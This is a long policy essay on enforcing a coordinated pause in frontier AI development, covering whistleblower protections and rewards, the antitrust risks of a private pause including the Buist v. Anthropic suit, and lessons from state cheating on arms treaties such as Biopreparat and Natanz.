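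SB 53 could help enforce a pause, though it does not mention one. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for violations. If a developer wrote its voluntary pacing commitments into this framework, its employees could lawfully report it for breaking them. The developer could still drop those commitments, but it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Other developers would then see it leave the agreement, and an open departure is much less dangerous than secret cheating.

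In New York, by contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped the original's entire section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York staff still have the state's general whistleblower law, which Sayidali and colleagues single out as protecting more than reports of legal violations.

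The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the lost pay, and they could not sign these rights away in a contract.

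In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which was its best chance of passing. In mid-November senators were still considering what to attach to their version of the bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Gitau and colleagues support the proposal but list several gaps. Two would matter a great deal in a pause:

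- The bill covers violations of federal law only. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would need to show a danger as well.
- It leaves out people who test a developer's models for an independent organisation. The METR staff stationed inside Anthropic would apparently be outside its protection, although they may be the first outsiders to notice an undeclared run.

They add that many AI researchers' visas depend on their employer, so researchers who are dismissed could also lose the right to stay in the country.

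The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, runs a channel where insiders can report anonymously. Gitau and colleagues call it the first in the world to specialise in AI. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the act, but they receive no reward. The act also doesn't limit the pace of development, so an insider reporting a hidden project would have to connect it to a breach of the act, such as a failure to assess the project's risks.

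Only one of these measures would pay whistleblowers, and it covers chips. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would create a reward programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to co-sponsor Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), and it then went to the House. Informants could report confidentially and would get 10–30% of the resulting penalty (Lawfare). In the House version, the penalty must be above $1 million and people who aren't American citizens can also claim, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

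These rewards could be large. Lawfare mentions several smuggling cases from 2024 with shipments worth more than $100 million each. A fine equal to the value of one such shipment would bring the informant between $10 million and $30 million. But IAPS's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* points out that smugglers are often small resellers in places like Singapore or Malaysia. The bureau may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no American presence or little money, in which case the informant would get nothing.

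### What a pause would have to add

An employee needs to know what counts as a violation. A complaint that the company "is moving faster than it promised" is an opinion, but log files can prove that it trained a model with twice the permitted computing power and left it out of its declaration. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called in September for a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Rules precise enough for third parties to verify would also help insiders, though the statement did not propose a channel for them. The rules should also prohibit concealing work from inspectors, because an employee may see the concealment without knowing the size of the training run.

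A whistleblower's report has to reach a body that can understand it. A state attorney general has lawyers and investigators but may not be able to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The body would need technical staff who could assess an engineer's evidence within days, and the power to send inspectors. It should also be independent of the companies and, as far as possible, of any government that might be protecting its own developer.

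Employees must be able to hand over evidence without breaking the law. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That would probably be enough if the pause were an American law. If it were a voluntary agreement, breaking it might not violate any law, and an engineer who reported a breach could be liable for disclosing secrets. The Act also doesn't cover disclosures to an international inspectorate, so a treaty would need its own immunity. That immunity should cover records of what the company trained and when, but it need not cover the model's weights, which an informant has no reason to take.

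The award has to make up for what the informant stands to lose. An engineer on the median Anthropic pay of $557,000 might hold $1 million in unvested shares, about four years' worth of the equity part of that pay. If reporting means losing the shares and spending five years in a job that pays $200,000, the total loss is about $2.8 million. If the engineer thinks the report has an even chance of leading to an award, the award has to be at least $5.6 million for the engineer to break even.

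With a 20% share, the engineer would break even only if the fine reached $28 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would bring at most $300,000 per violation, or about half a year's pay. Protection can partly replace a reward. If the law guaranteed the engineer's shares, the break-even award would fall to $3.6 million. Courts have not settled whether lost pay includes equity, so Gitau and colleagues want Congress to say explicitly that it does.

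Senior staff may hold far more company stock, so they can lose money by reporting even if nobody retaliates. An executive with $50 million in stock would lose $10 million if the news cut the share price by a fifth. No reward is likely to persuade everyone at that level to report, but that isn't necessary if some people further down know enough to prove the case.

Rewards should not depend on collecting a fine, which may be as hard here as it is with chip smugglers. The members of a pause could instead pay rewards from the deposits suggested earlier as security for fines, with a guaranteed minimum of, say, $5 million for evidence that inspectors confirm. If six members each set aside $50 million, the fund could pay that minimum 60 times, and each member's share would be small compared with what it spends on computing power.

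## When antitrust law treats the pause itself as the cartel

Amnesty and rewards can help expose a company that secretly breaks a pause. But American antitrust law already offers both to people who report illegal agreements among competitors, and a pause that companies arrange among themselves may be such an agreement. The government could then be paying informants to expose the companies that kept the pause.

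### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court doesn't ask why the competitors made it or whether it did any harm.

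The two chemical firms limited output when they agreed to sell 30 units each instead of 40. Rival developers that agree to stop training or releasing models appear to be doing the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court taking this view would condemn a pause without considering its purpose.

The developers may not help their case much by replying that a pause leaves existing models on sale and restricts only the development of new ones. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Like that agreement, a pause delays better products, though a court might be kinder to AI developers because the carmakers were accused of holding back a technology that protects the public.

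*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead cites for the strict rule, also gives the developers some hope. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, because a league can't exist without some agreements among its teams, but it still struck the limits down under the rule of reason. AI developers would have a harder time making the league's argument, because they have sold competing models for years without any such agreement.

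Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

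Felstead thinks a court might treat frontier AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The point about outsiders seems weak, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer. The size of the danger is a better argument, but a judge could accept it and still conclude that Congress should make the exception.

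Even a company that won in court might regret joining the pause. Felstead points to years of litigation, class actions and treble damages (three times the victims' loss). State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

### The features that hold a pause together also prove an agreement

Companies that each decide separately to slow down have not made an agreement, so section 1 does not apply to them. Felstead's most awkward point for supporters of a pause is that the commitments, notification duties, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause work also show a court that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A judge could use a monthly scorecard like the lysine cartel's to see what each company had promised and whether it had kept the promise.

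*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models. The last column of the table follows Felstead's assessment.

| Version | What developers promise | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
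| Voluntary pausing | Nothing binding | Nobody, apart from the public and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Mutual auditor | Each promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails | The auditor | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Pausing agreement | Each promises the others | The other developers, backed by contractual penalties | The developers together | High |
| Required pausing | Nothing to one another, because the law orders it | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

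Among the private versions, voluntary pausing is the safest legally but also the easiest to abandon. *Coordinated Pausing* favors any of the other three versions over it, and considers a mutual auditor close to the best balance between what is good for society and what is achievable.

A shared auditor gives developers only limited legal protection. Each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still stops another's work. American courts can treat separate deals with a middleman as a single conspiracy if each firm joined on condition that its rivals did too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld such a finding against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit their sales to warehouse clubs. Anthropic has publicly described this kind of condition, saying it would expect to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same.

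An auditor that monitors the pause could also be liable. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for helping to run cartels, and the EU's highest court upheld one of the fines in 2015. An evaluator like METR would be wise to get legal protection before agreeing to police a pause among its clients.

*Coordinated Pausing*, which claims no expertise in antitrust, suggests that developers could make their commitments independently, report dangerous capabilities without mentioning plans to pause, share as little commercially sensitive information as possible and avoid retaliating against companies that stay out. These precautions are probably sensible legally, but they would make the pause fragile, because developers afraid to discuss their plans would have to guess whether a rival had stopped. About 80% of the international cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied exchanged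 figures on sales, production or prices so that members could check on one another.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in northern California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, which would leave subscribers with less for their money.

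The plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published the essay and the heads of the other companies endorsed it, but they trace its beginnings to the employees' statement in July. They object to the companies restraining themselves by private agreement, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements control its safety.

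*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' evidence consists entirely of executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also rely on the order of events. Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need a waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They want a jury trial, treble damages and an injunction against the alleged coordination.

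The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Publicly endorsing an idea is not a promise to carry it out, and no rival has committed to matching Anthropic's delay of its next model. The plaintiffs would also have to show what better models they would otherwise have had, which is largely guesswork. Lehane's statement could be more useful to them than the essay because it points to private talks, and they could demand records of them if the judge lets the case proceed.

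Anthropic has also made clear that much of its restraint depends on its rivals. In October it filed an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the industry does so together. When a company does something that would make business sense only if its rivals did the same, courts often treat this as a sign of an agreement. The filing could therefore help the plaintiffs if all four companies later slowed down at once.

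No court seems to have ruled on the merits by early December, so the complaint remains one side's account. The complaint may already be making companies more careful about what they promise one another.

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei's essay said the government would not have to join the companies' talks, only "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but thought the companies could start without an exemption or new legislation.

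People who disagree about the antitrust risk may have different activities in mind. Two companies can probably compare safety tests without much risk, but promising each other to delay a model could lead to a section 1 case. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

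The companies later went further and approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means protecting an established business from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, according to Huamani.

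Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible. A company afraid to slow down alone could reasonably accept either, since both would restrain its rivals.

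Under regulation the government writes the terms, but under a broad exemption the companies could choose limits that suit them. The critics' suspicion has some support in the history of cartels, many of which froze market shares or worked to keep newcomers out. That history is a good argument against a broad exemption, but a weaker one against a narrow exemption that lets the government see and reject the terms.

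### Who could gain by denouncing a private pause

Leniency has already exposed one agreement to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel.

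It is less clear whether the US Justice Department's programme would cover an AI pause. The programme gives immunity from criminal charges, which the department brings mainly for price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up markets. The department has treated limits on output as part of such schemes, but it has also long said that it may bring a civil case instead where the law is unsettled or the issues are new. An openly announced safety pause fits that description quite well, and if the pause isn't a crime, companies have no criminal charges to seek immunity from.

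The department's reward programme also requires a criminal case and a link to the Postal Service. The used-car case suggests that the postal link can be easy to establish, so the harder question for an informant would again be whether the pause was a crime. It is unclear how the department would treat a report about an AI pause. It keeps leniency applications confidential, so outsiders might not know if somebody had already applied.

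If the American programme does cover a pause, it could discourage companies from proposing one, because it denies immunity to the clear leader or originator of a conspiracy. The complaint in *Buist* treats Amodei's essay as the offer that the other companies accepted, so Anthropic might be the one company that could not get immunity.

Private damages could also encourage a company to confess. Suppose a slowdown by four companies cost each company's subscribers a total of $100 million. Trebled damages would come to $1.2 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the four. Under a 2004 law, a company that gets leniency and helps the plaintiffs owes only the actual loss on its own sales, here $100 million. The other three would have to cover the remaining $1.1 billion, or about $367 million each if they split it equally.

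A company that considers the pause lawful still has little reason to confess. If nobody confesses and the plaintiffs win, its equal share of the damages is $300 million. Confessing costs it $100 million for certain, so on expected cost alone it should confess only if it thinks the plaintiffs have more than a one in three chance of winning. But one company's confession would make the plaintiffs much more likely to beat the others, so each company would have to worry that another might confess, even if the pause was lawful.

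A company that wanted the race to resume would have more to gain from denouncing the pause as a cartel. It might be a laggard that disliked its quota, or a secret cheat that expected inspectors soon. Its complaint could burden its rivals with lawsuits just when they should be responding to its violation. The rivals could hardly punish it together without adding to the evidence against themselves.

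Leniency is less of a threat to the pause when the pause's terms are public. Prosecutors offer leniency to get evidence they lack, and an informant can't offer them what the companies have already published. Publishing the terms also makes it harder to hide a side deal on prices, though it doesn't make an illegal agreement legal, as *Buist* shows.

A 2020 federal law protects workers from retaliation when they report criminal antitrust violations. It may therefore protect an engineer who reports a private pause in the reasonable belief that it is a criminal conspiracy. A colleague who reports that the company secretly broke the pause may have less protection, because breaking a voluntary agreement may not violate any law.

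### Four ways to make a pause lawful

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, and also suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance. A business review letter and a narrow exemption fall between these two options.

| Remedy | Stops federal antitrust cases | Stops private lawsuits | Obliges developers to pause | Who writes the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute requiring a pause | Yes | Largely | Yes | Congress or a regulator |
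| Business review letter | Usually, while it lasts | No | No | The companies, in a plan they submit |
| Agency guidance | Often, while it lasts | No | No | The companies, within published principles |
| Narrow exemption | Yes | Yes, if Congress says so | No | The companies, within conditions set by Congress |

A statute would do the most to keep a moratorium stable. Felstead argues that if the law required each developer to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. A regulator could punish violators without asking their rivals to resume racing, and an employee who exposed a hidden project would be reporting a violation of the law. Ordinary collusion would also be harder, because the companies would have no reason to negotiate limits with one another. But they could lobby for weak limits, or for rules that only large companies can afford to follow.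 Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming soon.

A state could also pass such a law. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed California to run a programme restricting the supply of raisins, even though the growers could not lawfully have done the same by private agreement. Later cases require a state to have a clear policy and to supervise private companies actively when they carry it out. A state that merely approved the companies' own agreement would give them little protection from antitrust law.

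Business review letters are quicker. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department used a fast-track version to clear joint work by medical suppliers during the pandemic. Approving a pause would be a much bigger step, because the suppliers' work was meant to increase supply and a pause would restrict it. A letter would also not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing.

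The department can withdraw its approval, and that risk makes a pause less stable. In the earlier example with a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the other companies had about 13 months to catch one that cheated. If there were also a 2% chance each month that the department ended the pause by withdrawing its approval, the effective discount factor would fall to 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and they would have less than ten months. But a letter is also a fairly good safeguard against collusion, because the companies have to disclose the plan in advance and the letter covers only what they disclosed.

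Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would reach more companies, including newcomers that had no part in drafting a plan. It could explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason, and rule out discussion of prices, customers or release dates beyond what the pause needs. The agencies have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, according to Felstead, and several submissions ask them to protect joint safety work.

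Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and several favoured guidance or letters. One preferred guidance because agencies can easily amend or withdraw it. The same expert warned that if agencies started weighing safety against competition, other social goals could follow. Being easy to change is an advantage when technology changes fast, but a drawback for companies deciding whether to commit to a pause that might last years. Guidance also can't overrule the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers*.

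A narrow exemption could protect companies from private lawsuits as well, which would make them more willing to use auditors, deposits and penalties, but it would not oblige anyone to join or stay. One expert in the Chamber's survey pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. To guard against that, Congress could protect only limits on specified training and research, require public terms and independent auditors, let newcomers join on fair terms, and end the exemption after a fixed period.

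The Defense Production Act already gives companies a similar defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, provided they follow its rules. Officials supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. The government would have to decide that an AI pause served national defence, which is hard to imagine from an administration that called the companies' request moat-digging. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies from the European Commission.

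An exemption should also leave antitrust leniency and whistleblower rewards in force for any conduct it does not cover. If executives used a meeting about training limits to fix subscription prices, an employee who reported them should be able to claim a reward without putting the pause at legal risk.

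## When the violator is a government

The amnesties, rewards and inspections described so far depend on a government that wants to catch whoever breaks the pause. If a government runs a secret project itself, or shelters a company that does, the people who could stop the project are hiding it.

### No authority above the state

No court can make the United States or China pay a fine for breaking a pause. Amnesty is also hard to promise to a state, because a state that confesses must trust foreign governments not to change their minds later. In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

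Informants also face much greater danger. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, ran Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. He went home the next February after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

| Lesson from cartels | Does it survive when a state cheats? |
|---|---|
| Detect cheating fast | Yes, and it matters more, because a state can put more money and people into a hidden project |
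| Aim penalties at the violator | Partly: other countries can cut off its chips, but nobody can collect a fine |
| Make insiders distrust one another | Weakly, because the state can watch its staff and threaten their families |
| Offer amnesty to the first to report | Only for people and companies the state can't reach |

The last row consists mainly of foreign suppliers. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, worked for the smuggling network that sold Pakistani centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya. He said in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment of centrifuge parts to Libya, which Western authorities stopped in October 2003. A government that buys its AI chips abroad would also have suppliers who could inform on it, though it would have fewer if it made its own chips.

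### Biopreparat and its 40,000 employees

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing and producing biological weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it while secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat employed about 40,000 people, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, put the whole programme's workforce at about 70,000.

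The United States had suspected a violation for years. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology institute, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how big the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Alibek defected in 1992 and added detail.

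Many people kept the Soviet biological weapons programme secret, but most of them knew only part of it. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme was more highly classified than even nuclear weapons work because it was about to become illegal. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with a staff of about 4,200, only about 30 people had the clearance that revealed the offensive purpose.

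The KGB also told the scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, and Soviet officials toured its former laboratories in 1972 but apparently came away unconvinced. Engineers on a government's secret AI project would probably be told similar things about their rivals, and some would believe them. Others might like the funding. Zilinskas quotes a remark attributed to Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who promoted the Soviet programme, that nobody would pay for medicines but that offering one weapon would bring "full support."

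The earlier secrecy calculation gave each insider a 2% chance of reporting each year. If only 300 people understood what Biopreparat was for, one major defection in the 14 years after the treaty took effect implies a rate of about 0.02% per insider per year, more than 80 times lower. At that rate, a project with 100 insiders would have only about a 2% chance of leaking within a year. One defection is very little data, and 300 is a guess, but if more people knew, the rate would be even lower.

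The response was also slow:

- In May 1990, months after Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain confronted Moscow in private. Mikhail Gorbachev denied everything.
- In 1991 American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites, where their hosts lied about what they were seeing.
- In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered it to stop.
- In September 1992 Russia promised access to its military laboratories, but it never opened them, and the talks were dead by 1996.

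Washington and London wanted to settle the matter quietly to avoid weakening Gorbachev. Cartel members who forgave a cheat similarly weighed the harm a fight would do them. More than two years passed between the first defection and the admission, even though the defector was senior and his information was good. The members of an AI pause could not safely wait that long.

### Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the group had also released evidence in January 1999 that Iran had hired several Russian bioweapons scientists.

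American officials later said they had already been watching Natanz. The exiles described it as a nuclear fuel plant. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant, which could also produce material for bombs. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant.

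It is unclear how much credit insiders deserve. The exile group said it had sources inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence supplied the information. Either way, publication made a difference, because inspectors can ask about a public accusation, and an intelligence agency may otherwise keep what it knows secret to protect its sources.

The accusation also came before the plant at Natanz was enriching uranium on any scale. Iran argued that it did not have to declare the plant yet, because its agreement with the IAEA required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors later found that Iran had broken other rules by secretly enriching small amounts of uranium elsewhere. A pause should therefore require members to declare large data centres when construction starts. If they had to declare only training runs, a state could legally build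 everything it needed to break the agreement.

Iran suspended uranium enrichment in 2003 and resumed it in 2006. UN sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its centrifuges, a 2015 agreement and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 followed. Other governments had time to respond because the program was exposed early, but they still had to work out what to do.

### Why states refuse inspectors

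Governments could in principle avoid such long uncertainty by letting inspectors in, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections able to reveal cheating often reveal other things too, such as weak points in the country's defences. The usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, doesn't account for why states refuse inspections that could remove that fear.

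Inspections must therefore catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable, while revealing so little else that the inspecting state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If no level of inspection does both, no agreement is possible.

With the earlier payoffs (10 a month for complying, 16 for cheating and 4 after detection) and discount factor of 0.95, inspectors need just over a 5% chance of catching cheating each month to deter it. If a hidden project also has a 1% chance each month of winning a decisive lead worth 100 a month, inspectors would need about an 18% chance.

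The inspecting state loses 6 a month if the pause ends, which is worth 120 today. It will keep the agreement only if the secrets it learns are worth no more than that. Suppose the value of those secrets rises steadily with the chance of catching a cheat:

| Value of the secrets revealed per percentage point of monthly detection | Highest detection chance that is safe | Deal possible if cheating can't win a decisive lead | Deal possible if it can |
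|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 12% | Yes | No |
| 30 | 4% | No | No |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. If cheating were certain to be detected after a month, a cheat in this example would end up with 92 instead of 200. So a decisive lead doesn't rule out an agreement by itself, but it does raise the amount of inspection needed, which may be more than a state can safely accept.

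Their historical evidence covers Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Britain resisted inspections in the interwar years because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise limited weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

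Iraq is the most troubling case. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, because Saddam believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the invasion of 2003. The Russian military also obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, demanding access to American military laboratories in return, but it had a great deal to hide. Refusing an inspection is therefore ambiguous evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues propose presuming that a state which refuses access is cheating, which would have been correct for Russia but not for Iraq.

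### Data centres and model weights

Inspecting commercial AI data centres looks manageable. Large data centres are few and conspicuous. Private companies own many of them, and an inspector who counts chips at a commercial site learns little about the country's armed forces. Military and intelligence data centres are harder to inspect, because officials there would reasonably fear spying.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to limit the military ones without losing the civilian ones. The same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor, so inspectors may need to examine code, training data or the model itself.

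Model weights make the trade-off much worse. A rival that learns how a warship works still has to build one, but a rival that copies a model's weights needs only chips to run it. The United States has the most to lose because it currently has the best models. Inspectors could reduce the risk by using sealed equipment that reports only whether a training run stayed within the limit, but both sides would have to trust that equipment, and the technology is still immature.

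A list of a country's data centres would also show its rivals what to attack. A government that fears sabotage or air strikes may therefore hide some sites even if it has no plan to break the pause, and its rivals would probably treat any hidden site they found as proof of cheating.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to deal with a cheating state. Scher wrote it with three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored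 facilities.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that would decide by consensus, and other countries could join it later. Any member of the agreement could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council agreed, the country concerned would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness when the suspect sits on the council, because China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspect no such veto. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both powers run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the inspectorate learns. It also forbids members to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance.

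The same consensus rule would apply to official penalties, such as extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions. An accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but it could block any council ruling against it.

Individual members could still act without the council. The draft authorises "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes, against anyone if there is credible evidence that they are developing superintelligence. Members should try other measures first unless time is short, explain publicly what they are attacking, and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

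Destroying a data centre is a targeted penalty of the kind that worked for cartels, because it hurts the violator more than a resumed race would and directly slows its project. The threat is credible against a weak state but much less so against a nuclear power, because a strike could start a war that harms the attacker more than the violation did. Under the draft, states would also declare where their chips are while authorising others to bomb them, which worsens the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Cutting off chips and chipmaking equipment is a safer penalty, but it works slowly against a country with its own chip factories.

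### Asylum and payment for foreign informants

The draft protects employees, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations, along with their families. It cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting, and it treats retaliation as a violation of the agreement. But a government already breaking the agreement would hardly hesitate to retaliate as well. The draft's provision for asylum, with travel documents and help in leaving, is more useful because another government can deliver it.

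Asylum for defectors has precedents. A 1949 American law lets up to 100 defectors a year settle in the United States with their families for reasons of national security or intelligence, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. But asylum helps only those who can leave, and a government can take the passports of engineers it suspects or keep their children in the country.

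Scher and colleagues leave payment out of the draft, noting that a reward might look like paying people to betray their countries. The objection is fair, and it applies to asylum too. A fund that pays Chinese engineers for information about secret Chinese projects would look much like American espionage to Beijing, and Washington would see a Chinese fund the same way. Either government could also use such a fund as cover for ordinary spying.

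Both might find the scheme more acceptable if the international inspectorate ran it, offered the same terms to citizens of every member state, and accepted only evidence of violations. Informants could report the location of an undeclared data centre or the size of a training run, but the inspectorate would refuse model weights, source code and military plans. By joining, a state would agree in advance that such reports are lawful, though it might still prosecute the informant for something else.

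False reports are another danger. An Iraqi defector code-named "Curveball" received asylum in Germany after describing mobile bioweapons laboratories. The United States used his story in its case for invading Iraq, and in 2011 he admitted that he had made it up. During a pause, a false report could trigger a strike, which could do far more damage than a wasted inspection. Governments could give temporary refuge to anyone with a plausible report but pay only after inspectors or independent intelligence had confirmed it.

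I don't expect these measures to produce many informants from inside a closed state. They may work better on scientists who already travel abroad and on foreign suppliers.

### How the right to leave affects cheating

A government that no longer wants a pause can leave openly or cheat in secret, and the rules for leaving affect which it prefers. The superintelligence draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or permanently disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The state can still face strikes afterwards.

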